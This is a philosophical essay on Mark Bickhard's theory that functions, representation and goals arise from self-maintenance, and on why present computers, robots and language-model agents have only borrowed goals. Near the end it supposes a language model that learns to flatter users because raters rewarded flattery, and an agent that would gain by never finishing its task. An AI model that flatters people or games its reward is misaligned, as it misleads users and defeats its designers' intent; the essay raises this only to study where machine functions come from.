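# Mark Bickhard on whether machines can have goals of their own

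## How self-maintenance is supposed to produce norms

Mark Bickhard is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lehigh University. His *Vita* (2016) lists degrees in mathematics, statistics and human development from the University of Chicago, and a chair at Lehigh in cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge since 1990. He developed interactivism, the theory that representing consists in anticipating how interactions with the world can go. Since the early 1990s he has written about how the theory bears on robots and artificial intelligence, and in 1995 he published a book with Loren Terveen on the foundations of artificial intelligence.

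A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees, and a chess program tries to checkmate its opponent. For Bickhard, whether these targets belong to the machines or to the people who built and use them depends on what it takes for something to go right or wrong for a system. Philosophers use the word *normativity* for the property of being able to go right or wrong, succeed or fail, or be true or false. Animals seem to have this property, but a rock seems to lack it, since it makes no mistake when it rolls downhill. Bickhard traces the difference to thermodynamics.

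### From atoms to bacteria

Bickhard (2008), in *The interactivist model*, starts from the claim that the world consists of processes, so he needs to explain why some patterns of process last. An atom lasts because it sits in an energy well, and only a collision with enough energy can break it up. It can last for billions of years even in isolation. A far-from-equilibrium process lasts only while energy or matter flows through it. If it is isolated from its surroundings, it runs down to equilibrium and ceases to exist.

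The most basic process of this kind in Bickhard's account is a vat of chemicals that an experimenter keeps reacting by pumping in fresh supplies, perhaps to study the patterns that form. Unlike the atom, these patterns last only while certain conditions are met. The pumps alone maintain those conditions, and the chemicals do nothing to keep the pumps running.

Bickhard calls a process *self-maintenant* if it helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence, as a candle flame does. The flame's heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, melts the wax so that it can climb the wick, and vaporises it there. The heat also sets up convection, which draws in oxygen and carries off waste. But a flame cannot detect when the wax is running low, and it cannot do anything except burn.

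The bacterium, an example Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, can change what it does. It swims while it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles when it is heading towards less. Swimming helps it only in the first condition, and the bacterium can detect which condition it is in and switch. Because it keeps up its own self-maintenance as conditions change, Bickhard calls it *recursively self-maintenant*. He places the flame and the bacterium at the low end of an open-ended scale of *autonomy*, the capacity to use one's environment to maintain one's own existence. All living things are on the scale.

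In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as self-maintaining. They are more cautious about systems that involve only feedback. The howl of a public-address system contributes to its own existence, but the amplifier does nearly all the work of sustaining it, whereas a cell contains the machinery that converts energy into useful forms and repairs damage. They also contrast the cell with a rock, which can be split anywhere into two smaller rocks, while splitting a cell at an arbitrary point usually destroys it.

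Allen and Bickhard (2011), in *Normativity*, place norms early in this series. They deny that the flame is an agent, but they hold that any system contributing to its own maintenance "has a normative stake in its own existence", whether or not it is alive.

### Serving a function and having one

In Bickhard's sense, an activity *serves a function* when it contributes to the continued existence of a far-from-equilibrium system. A function is always for a particular system, so a tapeworm's hooks serve a function for the tapeworm but not for its host. Function also depends on an activity's actual effect. Swimming up a sugar gradient serves a function for a bacterium, but Bickhard points out in *Developmental Normativity and Normative Development* (2006) that swimming up a saccharin gradient is dysfunctional, even though the bacterium behaves the same way. Taken strictly, the definition covers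 even the pumps on the vat, because they help keep the pattern inside stable. But the vat's chemicals play no part in their own upkeep, so they have no stake in it.

A heart's function is to pump, even when it pumps badly. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats such cases as a test of any theory of function, which must allow a part to operate and still count as malfunctioning. Bickhard's account does this through *functional presupposition*. One activity presupposes another if it cannot serve its function, or cannot serve it as well, without the other; this does not imply any thought. Tissues need food and oxygen, and nothing can deliver these unless a carrier such as blood circulates. Blood cannot circulate unless something at the heart's location pumps. Delivery therefore presupposes circulation, and circulation presupposes pumping. The heart has the function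 of pumping because the rest of the body relies on it in this way. The body still relies on the heart when it falters, so a faltering heart is failing to perform its function.

Because serving a function comes before having one, an activity can serve a function that no part has. Christensen and Bickhard give the example of the calf muscles, which help to move blood during walking; passengers who sit still through a long flight can develop clots. If each part must be assigned a proper function, it is awkward to decide whether pumping blood is a function of the calf. Christensen and Bickhard need only say that leg movement contributes to circulation. Their approach also allows some failures to be more serious than others. Heart failure kills because every cell depends on circulation, while a mildly short-sighted monkey may get by on its hearing and the alertness of its companions.

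### The rival account

The dominant view instead bases function on history. On the *etiological account*, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a kidney has the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured ancestral kidneys for doing so. This account can explain malfunction. A diseased kidney that filters nothing still has the function of filtering, because it belongs to a line that selection preserved for filtering. The account also explains why kidneys exist, and Mossio and colleagues (2009), who favour a self-maintenance view, agree that functions seem to explain the existence of the parts that have them.

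Bickhard objects to this with a thought experiment from Millikan's own work, in which a lion suddenly comes into existence, molecule for molecule the same as a lion in the zoo. Its heart beats and its kidneys filter, but it has no ancestors, so on the etiological account none of its organs has a function. Millikan accepts this consequence for accidental doubles. Bickhard thinks it shows that functions, on her account, are epiphenomenal, meaning that they have no causal effects, because the two lions behave identically even though only one has functions. The problem also arises for real organs. When an organ first does something useful, selection has not yet had time to act, so an etiologist must deny that the organ has that function yet.

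Etiologists can reply that selection is a real, though distant, cause, and that many sciences explain things by distant causes. Christensen and Bickhard don't object to distant causes. They object that the etiological account makes function *consist* in having a certain history, when having that history has no effects beyond those of the organ's present structure. They concede that this matters only if functions ought to be causal properties, and an etiologist need not agree that they should. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, differs from the real thing only in where it came from, but is still a forgery. The lion example therefore shows a drawback of the etiological account without refuting it, though the drawback is serious if functions are to be the basis of goals that steer behaviour.

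The charge of circularity is more serious. Selection favours traits that are useful to organisms, and being useful is already a way of being good, so the argument is that etiologists presuppose a norm when they derive norms from selection. Etiologists can answer that selection requires only that a trait raise the number of surviving offspring, which is a plain causal fact, and that "useful" is shorthand for this. But if that is right, contributing to survival is also a plain causal fact, and Bickhard's functions contain nothing else. So either usefulness is normative and the etiological account is not basic, or it is not normative and Bickhard has no norms either.

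### Hume's gap

The dispute goes back to David Hume's doubt that anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". In the usual reconstruction, an argument with purely factual premises can introduce new terms only by definition. One can then replace each defined term with its definition until only factual terms remain, so the conclusion was factual all along. Bickhard replies that some definitions do not permit this replacement. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, for example, define "point" and "line" together, through the relations between them, and supply no phrase that could replace either word. If such *implicit definition* is legitimate, the argument fails. One possible objection is Beth's theorem, by which implicit and explicit definition are equally powerful in standard first-order logic. Bickhard answers that the equivalence fails in many other logics, and that even where it holds, the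 two kinds of definition agree only in what they apply to. He acknowledges that even a successful reply would only defeat a proof that norms cannot emerge from facts, and that he would still have to show how they do.

### Why a norm and not just an effect?

A flame draws in oxygen, and so it goes on burning. Why call that a success?

For Bickhard, a contribution counts as functional in relation to stability, and such contributions make a difference to how the world proceeds. He writes in a note that "The point here is not that stability is itself normative". Christensen and Bickhard add that a contribution can succeed or fail in supporting the system. They also deny that their definition of autonomy already contains the norm. An autonomous system has both an overall cohesion and processes that do work, and either can occur without the other. A rock is cohesive though no work keeps it so,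 and many processes do work that doesn't contribute to their own cohesion. One can therefore describe the cohesion in physical terms and then use it as the standard for judging the work.

This removes the circle, but it is less clear that it yields a standard. A draught also has an effect, since it helps put the flame out, and one could rate draughts by how well they do that. Bickhard therefore needs a reason to treat persistence, rather than extinction, as the standard. The best answer open to him is that no observer chooses it. The flame exists only while certain conditions hold, so once it goes out there is no flame for which extinction could be an achievement. There is no such standard for a rock, because it doesn't have to do anything to remain a rock. The asymmetry between persistence and extinction is real, but it supports only the conditional claim that if there is to be a flame,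 oxygen must come in. That is enough to call the intake of oxygen functional in Bickhard's sense. The word "stake" may also suggest that burning matters to the flame, but the thermodynamics doesn't show this.

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, raises a similar doubt by asking who benefits. His main targets are neighbouring theories of self-producing systems, one of which he traces partly to Christensen and Bickhard. He argues that such theories fail to identify an individual that the process benefits. Self-organising processes also tend to maximise the flow of energy or matter through them, which undermines the conditions they depend on. The faster a candle burns, for example, the sooner it runs out of wax. The objection is strong against the flame but weaker against the bacterium, which changes course when the sugar thins out. Bickhard could limit his account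 to systems like the bacterium and lose little that he needs for the question about machines, but he would have to give up the claim that all self-maintenance produces norms.

Persistence also looks like a narrow standard for living things. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and die does nothing to keep itself alive. Christensen and Bickhard count species as autonomous systems held together by reproduction, so they can say the journey serves a function for the species, but the norm would then belong to the species rather than to the salmon.

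Bickhard's definition, taken literally, also lets a lucky accident serve a function. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, an online essay, describes someone who is out buying painkillers for a headache when a bomb destroys their office. The headache helped keep this person alive, so by that definition it served a function. Bickhard mentions accidental contributions in a note, calls them an interesting challenge, and defers his answer to another work. He can fairly say that headaches do not *have* the function of saving people from bombs, since nothing in the body relies on them for that. But this one still served it, and serving a function then means little more than doing some good once. The essay proposes requiring that a trait make its contribution regularly and reliably, under appropriate conditions. That would be a problem for Bickhard, because he locates the serving of a function in the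 system's current dynamics, and regularity concerns other occasions too.

This leaves open which occasions count and how alike they must be. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, calls this sort of problem a generality problem. A trait, an environment or a way of staying alive can be described in many ways, some broader than others, and whether a part is malfunctioning can depend on the description. For example, the sensor of the bacterium in saccharin works perfectly as a detector of molecules that fit its receptors but fails as a detector of food. The fact that the bacterium maintains itself does not settle which description is right.

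Winning aims mainly at a later version of the self-maintenance theory, and he raises the same problem against the etiological account, so it gives Millikan no advantage. The problem does little harm to the idea of serving a function, because a given stretch of swimming either brought in energy or did not, however one describes it. It is more serious for the idea of *having* a function, which requires saying exactly what the rest of the system relies on a part to do. Christensen and Bickhard partly answer it by describing an organism as a network of processes, each of which can operate only while the others stay within a certain range. For the heart, that range has firm physical limits, because cells die with too little blood flow. For an eye, the limits change with the surroundings, so one must still choose how to describe what the system relies on it to do.

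Even a definite standard may not guide the system it applies to. Carbon monoxide is bad for people by Bickhard's test, but they can't smell it, and the fact that it is bad for them doesn't by itself make them leave the room. The bacterium is in much the same position with regard to its own survival. It responds to a difference in concentration, which usually goes along with food. In saccharin there is a difference in concentration but no food, and the bacterium keeps swimming because it cannot detect its mistake.

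## How representation and goals arise from self-maintenance

Only an observer who knows some chemistry could detect the bacterium's mistake. Bickhard thinks a theory of representation must explain mistakes that a system can discover for itself. He thinks most theories fail to do this because they model representation on codes.

### Why codes cannot come first

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. This is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the dots mean only what the letter already meant, and only to people who know the dots, the letter and the rule connecting them. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), Bickhard argues that every code gets its content this way, from something that already has content. He therefore rejects *encodingism*, the view that all representation consists of states that stand for things by correspondence.

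Bickhard's central argument is a regress. One can define a symbol X in terms of Y, and Y in terms of Z, but the chain has to end, and no further symbol defines the last one. All anyone can say about it is that it represents whatever it represents, which gives it no content.

An encodingist can reply that the most basic symbols get their content from nature, so that a state of the visual system represents an edge because edges reliably cause it, and nobody has to set up the connection. Bickhard answers with the example of a neutrino detector, whose count varies lawfully with fusion in the sun. Physicists can learn about the sun from the count only because they already know about fusion, neutrinos and the link between them. Nothing in the count itself indicates what it correlates with, or even that it correlates with anything. He thinks the same is true of activity in the optic nerve.

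A causal theorist can agree that there is no knowledge of edges in the optic nerve and still hold that its activity is *about* edges because it correlates with them. It is harder to say which correlation counts. When someone looks at a table, their brain activity correlates with the table, but also with the state of the retina, the light in front of the eyes, the table as it was yesterday and the sunlight that fed the tree the table was made from. One could pick the correlate that makes the person's behaviour successful, but Bickhard replies that only an observer who can see both the person and the table can do that.

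Correspondence also makes it hard to explain how a representation could be wrong. Suppose that cows normally trigger a certain state, but one dark night a horse triggers it. The state could be mistaken, or it could be correctly representing "cow or horse". The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that the horse case is the mistake because it depends on the cow case. Horses would not trigger the state unless cows did, but cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard points out that a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter depends on the neurotransmitter in the same one-sided way. The poison may disrupt the cell, but the receptor has not misrepresented anything.

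### Errors that a system can detect

Millikan's historical approach explains error better. If a state's history determines what it is supposed to represent, the present situation can fail to match it, and Bickhard grants that this makes error possible. But he also asks for *system-detectable error*, which the system itself can detect, not only an observer. On Millikan's account, content depends on a history that the animal cannot consult. Even if the animal could consult it, it would have to compare that content with what is in front of it, which would require another representation of what is there.

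Sceptics have long argued that nobody can check their own beliefs, because that would mean stepping outside one's mind to compare them with the world. Many philosophers set the argument aside as insoluble, but Bickhard thinks they should not. He argues that some animals learn from their errors, which they could not do without detecting them, so any theory that rules out such detection must be false. He sums up the point in *Robots and Representations*: "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

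Bickhard's argument doesn't show that all learning requires anticipation. Learning from mistakes requires some signal that things have gone wrong, but pain could supply one. A frog that snaps at a bee might learn to avoid bees because the sting hurts, whether or not it had expected something different. Bickhard has a better case where nothing hurts the animal. *Motivation and Emotion* discusses habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated tone. The animal responds again when the tone gets quieter, which it shouldn't do if its nervous system were simply blocking the tone. This suggests that its nervous system was anticipating a tone of a certain loudness, so some very simple learning seems to work by anticipation.

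### Two flies and a worm

Bickhard bases his account of representation on functional presupposition, which he extends to conditions outside the body. A bacterium's swimming presupposes that there is sugar ahead, much as circulation presupposes a pumping heart. When an organism starts an activity, it in effect treats its surroundings as the kind in which that activity works, and Bickhard considers this the minimal form of representation because the organism may be right or wrong about them.

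Starting an activity also prepares an organism for a certain range of results. If the interaction goes outside that range, the organism's anticipation has failed. Bickhard's answer to the sceptic is that the organism can detect this mismatch without comparing a representation with the world, because both the preparation and the result are states of the organism.

A frog looking for food visually scans a spot, and the scan can end in either of two internal states, A or B. A small moving dot leads to A, and anything else leads to B. The scan sorts surroundings into two kinds, but state A does not describe the kind that produced it. Bickhard calls this *contact* with the environment. *Content* comes only from A's indication that the frog can flick its tongue at that spot and eat. This indication is about the spot, and it can be false. Most theories would treat A itself as meaning "fly", which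 Bickhard thinks confuses contact with content.

Now suppose there is a fly to the left, another to the right and a worm straight ahead. The frog has three indications, each pairing something it could do with an internal outcome it could expect. It has to choose among them, whereas a bacterium can let its current condition trigger its next movement. If the frog flicks at the fly on the left and misses, the expected outcome does not occur, and the frog can use that failure to decide what to do next. It might try again, turn to the other fly, or move somewhere with slower flies. If a hawk's shadow passes over, it could also jump into the water. Even with no fly in sight, the frog remains ready to set up the tongue-flicking indication if a fly appears. These conditional indications form a web because each outcome can open up further possibilities.

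The fly on the right might be a lead pellet. If the frog catches and swallows it, everything the frog anticipated up to that point has come true, but the pellet doesn't feed it. Bickhard allows for two kinds of detectable failure. A strategy may reach none of its expected outcomes, as when the frog missed the first fly, or it may reach one and still leave the goal unsatisfied, as when the frog swallows the pellet but stays hungry. The bacterium in saccharin has neither kind of failure, at least for a while, because its internal processes run as they would in sugar. An anticipation can therefore come true without helping the organism maintain itself. Evolution and learning may bring anticipation into line with self-maintenance, because animals that starve while their anticipations come true soon die, but Bickhard's definitions don't guarantee this.

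Bickhard also has to account for representations of objects and numbers in terms of this web. He suggests that, for an infant, a toy block is a cluster of possible looks, grasps and bites, and the infant can get from any of these to any other by turning the block over. The cluster survives if someone puts the block in a box, but not if someone burns the block. For numbers, he imagines a system that tries a strategy three times before giving up. Its operation is an instance of three, and a second system that interacted with the first could come to represent that property. These accounts are sketches, but a person whose goal is to prove a theorem needs representations of this kind.

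### What a goal is

Bickhard uses goals to explain representation, so his explanation would be circular if he defined a goal in the obvious way, as a representation of the state that someone wants to bring about. His 1993 paper instead describes a switch and a procedure. As long as a certain condition does not hold, the switch passes control to the procedure, which may pass it back for another test. Once the condition holds, control passes elsewhere. The surroundings influence the switch, but the switch does not have to represent them. Bickhard compares this to the test-and-operate loop that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960, with the representation of the goal removed.

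*Robots and Representations* shows how goals can guide choice without representation, though it does not define a goal separately. A program can indicate an interaction with a pointer (a stored address) to the routine that would carry it out. A second pointer picks out a memory location that will contain a 1 if the expected outcome occurs. The system then chooses the interaction whose indicated outcomes have the highest priority relative to its current set points. In *An Integration of Motivation and Cognition*, Bickhard gives the example of a set point for blood sugar. An organism only has to detect whether its blood sugar is above the threshold, and detecting a condition is not representing it. Once an organism can represent things, its goals can include represented states, such as a house it has only imagined.

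This avoids the circle, but the definition is easy to meet. Bickhard himself offers a thermostat as a trivial case: temperature bends a metal strip, which turns a furnace on or off. The procedure doesn't even have to tend to bring the condition about. Bickhard says the case is clearer if it does, but he is more interested in the switch as an internal sign of whether the condition holds. Taken literally, his definition would also cover a thermostat wired to a doorbell instead of a furnace. So it describes the structure of a goal without explaining why missing the goal counts as failing. To explain that, he returns to self-maintenance. In a note to *An Integration of Motivation and Cognition*, he makes success relative to attaining goals or, more generally, to the well-being of the organism.

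### Motivation as selection

Bickhard thinks a theory of motivation should explain why living things do one thing rather than another, because they must keep interacting with their surroundings to stay alive. Psychologists have often asked instead why an animal does anything at all, and have answered with drives that push it or incentives that pull it. On Bickhard's account, motivation is selecting what to do next, and representation is the anticipation that makes an informed selection possible. They are two aspects of one process, and neither needs its own module.

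Bickhard moves a little too quickly from metabolism to behaviour. A frog in winter keeps metabolising at the bottom of a pond while doing almost nothing that anyone would call an action. Bickhard can reply that keeping still is something a frog can select. But then the explanation rests entirely on selection, and the fact that living things can't stop metabolising adds little to it.

Unlike a thermostat, which has a set point but no alternatives to compare, the frog chooses among interactions by the outcomes it anticipates from them. Neither having a set point nor choosing in this way makes failure matter to the system. Bickhard admits that in the simplest cases failure has almost no effect beyond making the system leave the loop or try again. He considers this an advantage, because evolution could more easily have begun from something trivial. Failure has larger effects once it triggers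 learning, for example through a process that tries new ways of organising the system and stabilises only when interactions succeed.

Failure also matters to the frog because it will die if it repeatedly fails to eat. Bickhard derives this stake from self-maintenance, and it is separate from learning. A system could revise itself after every failed anticipation and still go on existing whatever happened, while a bacterium has a stake in finding sugar even if it never learns anything.

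### Goals that do not help anyone survive

If goals get their force from self-maintenance, it is hard to see why people play chess, climb mountains or starve themselves in protest.

Bickhard explains curiosity and the enjoyment of difficulty without assuming a separate drive for curiosity or mastery. A living system stays active even when it is not hungry or in pain, and learning preserves the interactions that succeed. An organism can also interact with its own uncertainty, which Bickhard takes to be the basis of emotion, and resolving that uncertainty is a kind of success. It will therefore tend to seek out things it has not mastered but expects to be able to master. Whether someone enjoys a mathematics problem or avoids it depends on whether they have learned to expect a solution or frustration. A toddler soon tires of picking grass, but may find it fascinating again years later as a botanist.

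This plausibly explains how such motives arise, but their success no longer depends on survival. The mathematician succeeds by resolving the uncertainty, whether or not this helps them stay alive. Bickhard can't easily reply that curiosity kept their ancestors alive, because he criticizes Millikan for basing norms on that kind of history. A better reply is that curiosity helps the mathematician now by preparing them for unfamiliar situations, but this fails for a hunger striker, who pursues a goal by giving up part of their own self-maintenance.

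In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend self-maintenance from the living body to a web of habits and skills. A habit strengthens itself through use. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but when many habits depend on one another, the web has its own identity and conditions under which it can continue.

They place every other goal beneath the maintenance of this web. To serve a guest ginger ale, a person needs both the drink and a glass, and can take the glass from a cupboard or borrow one from a friend. If neither works, the goal of serving ginger ale fails too, and the host has to find another way to be hospitable. Nesting goals in this way allows for failure, which a simpler definition does not. If a goal were just an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards, then wherever the system ended up would be its goal. The ultimate goal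 of every living thing would be to die, and no system could ever fail to reach its goal.

Barandiaran and Rama's approach fits the hunger striker better than Bickhard's does. The striker may have to refuse food to remain the person that years of political activity have made. But the approach has trouble with people who want to become someone else. A person trying to leave a religious order may have to break up most of the web of habits that, on this account, gives their goals their point. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that some habits survive and that the new life grows from them, but then replacing the web would explain more of the goal than maintaining it does. Another difficulty is that habits that harm a person can be very good at maintaining themselves.

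### Does representation need self-maintenance?

Correspondence may matter more to representation than Bickhard's attack on encodingism suggests. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a toy car that takes in a grooved card. A peg follows the groove and steers the wheels, so if the shape of the groove matches a maze, the car gets through. Cummins took this as a case of one structure representing another. Bickhard objects that if the car responded to magnetisation along the groove instead, a different structure in the same card would steer it. And if the aim were to hit a wall at a certain point, the card that steers the car safely through the maze would be the wrong one.

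This shows that the card does not determine its own content. But given the peg and the aim, the match between groove and maze explains why the car gets through, and a mismatch would explain a crash. Bickhard accepts something similar for contact. The frog's state A has to correlate with edible things often enough for tongue-flicking to keep the frog fed, even though the correlation does not supply the content. He also accepts that a system can build its own codes as shorthand for parts of its web of indications.

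Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, likewise connect error with learning, arguing that learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation. Fallible rational agents, they conclude, must therefore have representations whose vehicles, the physical states that carry the content, make a causal difference. This is compatible with holding that correspondence explains why a strategy suits the world, while anticipation explains how the agent finds out when it does not.

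Computation can also provide part of what is needed, as the pointers show. Bickhard presents his 1993 model within automata theory but holds that a full account would need more. The theory covers the order of steps in a process but not how long they take, which matters because a frog that works out the right flick too late misses the fly.

It is less clear what self-maintenance adds. *Robots and Representations* explains indication, choice and detectable error without appealing to it, and bases a robot's representations on the robot's ability to detect when they are false. *The interactivist model*, by contrast, ties the truth of an activity to its contribution to the system's autonomy. The two can be reconciled if detecting a mismatch is different from having a standard that makes it an error. A difference between an anticipated and an actual outcome is just a fact about a system, and Bickhard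 needs self-maintenance to make it a failure. Without that standard, the frog could still anticipate a mouthful, miss and try something else, but Bickhard would have no basis for saying that it had got anything wrong.

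## Why present machines have only borrowed functions and goals

A chess program can predict its opponent's reply, find that the prediction was wrong, and choose another plan. But nothing about the program's own existence makes the mismatch an error, because it goes on existing whether it wins or loses. Its designers and users can say that it has failed because they want it to play well. A *derived function* is a function that a thing has only relative to the purposes of its designers or users.

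Bickhard's case against present machines comes down to five steps:

1. Something has functions of its own only if it is a far-from-equilibrium process that contributes to its own existence.
2. It has goals of its own only if it has functions of its own, because otherwise missing a goal is not a failure for it.
3. Computers and robots consist of parts that persist when isolated, and nothing these machines do keeps them in existence.
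4. Computers and robots therefore have no functions or goals of their own.
5. When they succeed or fail, they do so only by the standards of their makers and users.

Bickhard argues for the link between functions and self-maintenance in his papers, and he applied it to machines in a 2015 interview. The conclusion about makers and users is an inference. Christensen and Bickhard discuss artefacts mainly to reject an analogy in which calling an organism organised means that it looks designed. They object that a plan in a designer's mind explains how organisation got into the artefact, but not what organisation is. They offer no theory of artefact functions, but they mention that someone can sit on a chair or stand on it to reach a high shelf. By their definition, any function the chair served would be for that person, not the chair.

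### Watson and the battery

In an interview written up by Faggella (2015) in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, Bickhard gave two reasons why IBM's Watson computer could not think. It doesn't interact with the world and, more fundamentally, "the interactions have to be normative". He explained that they have to be able to succeed or fail, whereas "computers simply aren't normative".

In August 2015, TechEmergence announced an interview with Bickhard about whether thinking requires a body. A body would let Watson interact with the world but would not make those interactions normative. Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, draws a similar conclusion from Bickhard's work. He criticises researchers who attach humanoid bodies to computers, because he sees a body as a system that helps keep itself in existence by dealing skilfully with its surroundings. On his reading, an intelligent machine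 would have to need its intelligence to keep working.

Bickhard also told Faggella that present robots "aren't far from equilibrium". They have a charged battery, he said, and they get closer to equilibrium as it runs down. A charged battery is itself some distance from equilibrium, but it will hold most of its charge for months on a shelf. When it does go flat, the robot is still intact and can be recharged, whereas a frog that runs out of energy dies and decays.

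The interview's most vivid claim, that every part of a computer or robot is like a rock, is Faggella's paraphrase, not a quotation. Faggella does quote Bickhard as saying that these machines "will never be able to (self-maintain)". However, the bracketed word is an insertion, and Bickhard then allows that future machines might be different.

Stable parts can't be enough to rule out a machine having goals of its own, because a bacterium has stable parts too. It consists of atoms, which are Bickhard's own standard example of things that persist in isolation. The difference has to lie in how the parts are organised. A cell must keep doing work to maintain its organisation, while a computer's chips stay in place when someone switches it off.

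### Is a running computer like the vat?

A *running* computer does need a constant supply of power. Without it, the pattern of charges in its working memory disappears, much as the pattern in Bickhard's vat of chemicals disappears when the pumps stop. The rock is a good comparison for the hardware, but the vat is a better one for the process running on it, because a chess program does nothing to keep the electricity on, just as the chemicals do nothing to keep the pumps going.

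This comparison slightly understates what a computer does to keep itself running. Most computers store each bit of working memory as a tiny charge that leaks away, so the machine has to rewrite its memory many times a second. A laptop also measures its own temperature and speeds up its fan when it gets hot. Both activities help the process continue, and the fan control changes with conditions, as the bacterium's behavior does. If a flame counts as self-maintenant because it draws in oxygen, a running laptop seems to count too.

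Christensen and Bickhard's contrast between the howling loudspeaker and the cell suggests a reply. The laptop doesn't repair its power supply, just as the howling loudspeaker doesn't repair its amplifier, whereas a cell repairs itself. But a flame didn't make its wick or wax either. If Bickhard excludes the laptop by requiring a system to build and repair its own machinery, he has to exclude the flame as well.

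Bickhard could concede this point with little damage to his argument. The laptop would then have functions of its own, namely cooling itself and refreshing its memory. Playing chess would not be one, because the fan works equally well whether the program is winning or losing.

A growing bacterium rebuilds itself from what it takes in, while a running computer only wears out. Bickhard has to rest his case on this difference rather than on the fact that people can switch computers off and on again, because a bacterial spore can also lie dormant for years with almost no metabolism and then start growing.

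### Simulated programs and simulated company

Some philosophers hold that having a goal is entirely a matter of organisation, so that a machine organised like a frog would have a frog's goals. In 2017 Bickhard asked a related question, whether robots could be genuinely social or only simulate being social. If one computer imitates another closely enough to run its chess program, the game is real, because the imitation carries out all the program's steps. Simulated sociality might be real in the same way, or it might be like a simulated flame, which can't melt wax.

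In *The Social Ontology of Persons*, Bickhard had earlier asked how human social life differs from that of a robot with elaborate social rules in its memory. He explains social life through shared understandings of a situation. Two people who meet by chance at a restaurant one Tuesday, and again the next week, may come to expect each other there without discussing it. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, though it hardly matters which. Such conventions get their force from what people could lose if the conventions failed, which for drivers includes their lives.

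This suggests why a robot that follows the same rules might still not be social. In a note to his 2017 discussion, Bickhard argues that agents with no stake in existing can have no stake in existing as social agents. He thinks the difference matters for ethics, and because simulated sociality might not be able to develop as human relationships do.

For Bickhard, the important fact about a driverless car is that it would go on existing if it stayed parked. A crash could destroy it, but a hammer can destroy a rock, so being destructible is not enough to give something goals of its own. His conclusion therefore depends on the link between norms and self-maintenance, and the comparison with simulation adds no independent support. Someone who rejects that link can say that pursuing checkmate is like running a program, in that a perfect simulation of it is the real thing. Bickhard's own 1993 definition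 of a goal, which a thermostat meets, allows this, but he denies that missing such a goal would be a failure for the machine.

### Language models

Bickhard worked out his theory before large language models existed. *Publications Chronologically*, his list of his own works, ends in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether he has written about such models since. Any claim about what his theory implies for them is an inference.

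In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a conclusion close to Bickhard's by a related route. They set three conditions for agency. An agent must sustain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the source of its own interactions, which it regulates by those norms. A patient may benefit from a nurse's care but is not acting. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions.

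They argue that ChatGPT does not sustain itself, and that it is hard even to say what individual would be doing the sustaining. It could be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes. ChatGPT's norms come from a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and its activity starts with a user's prompt. They concede that a model with memory, planning and tools is more of a source of its own interactions.

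They also cite a model's failure to notice its mistakes unless someone prompts it. This evidence is weaker now that newer models often correct themselves partway through a chain of reasoning. Bickhard's argument doesn't depend on it, since a system can detect that a result differs from what it anticipated and still have no stake in that result.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model borrows its purposes from the people who wrote its training texts, as well as from its makers and users. People wrote those texts for their own purposes, and the model's outputs inherit some of that structure. When a model reasons in writing and then acts on what it has written, Barandiaran and Almendros describe the result as a further layer of derived meaning.

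A language-model agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly, with tools and stored notes, to carry out a task. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, can be stored indefinitely, but a run of the agent stops if the power is cut. The run normally ends when the task is finished. If the agent were judged by how long its run continued, it would do best by never finishing, so the standard for doing the task well must come from somewhere else.

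A good agent may stay in service because customers pay for it, much as a sheepdog gets fed partly because it is useful to a farmer. But the dog's own body turns its food into muscle and bone, whereas people have to turn the customers' money into electricity and new chips. As with the laptop, this difference matters only if a system must contain the machinery that maintains it.

The table compares these cases. Its last row extends Bickhard's test to an example that is not his.

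| System | Persists when isolated? | Helps to maintain itself? | Switches activities to do so? | Functions of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pattern in a pumped vat | No | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | No | Yes | No | Yes, in a minimal sense |
| Bacterium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Battery robot | Its body does | No, according to Bickhard | No | No |
| Running language-model agent (extension of the test) | Its stored weights do, but the run does not | Barely, through cooling and memory refresh in its hardware | Only in controlling the cooling | None that its task would serve |

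### Whose purposes?

Derived functions are a problem for self-maintenance theories. A cigarette can work perfectly while it shortens its smoker's life, so its function can't consist in helping the smoker survive. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, counts artefact function among the approach's difficulties. On his own view, something has a function when it contributes to an agent's goal, which readily covers the cigarette.

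Bickhard could say the same, as long as he explains people's goals first. But some of those goals, like the hunger striker's, do nothing for survival, so his account of a machine's function can be no stronger than his account of the human goal behind it.

Nahas thinks that many twentieth-century thinkers had the order of explanation backwards. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who helped to found cybernetics, proposed that negative feedback explains purposive behaviour. On this view, a thermostat has a purpose in the same sense as an animal does. Nahas replies that a goal must belong to an agent. Christensen and Bickhard repeat an older objection, that the cyberneticians explained goals by feedback and then explained feedback as regulation towards a goal.

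The hardest cases for derived function are features of a machine that nobody intended. Suppose a company trains a language model on people's ratings, hoping for accurate answers, but the raters prefer flattery, so the model learns to flatter. The designers didn't want this, and the users may not want it either, so it is unclear who could have lent the model this function.

### Training as selection

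The etiological account bases functions on a history of selection. The model flatters because flattery won approval during training, so on this account the function of the flattery is to win approval, whatever anyone intended. Training preserves changes because of their effects, and that may be enough for the etiological account, even though training usually adjusts a single network while natural selection chooses among many individuals that reproduce.

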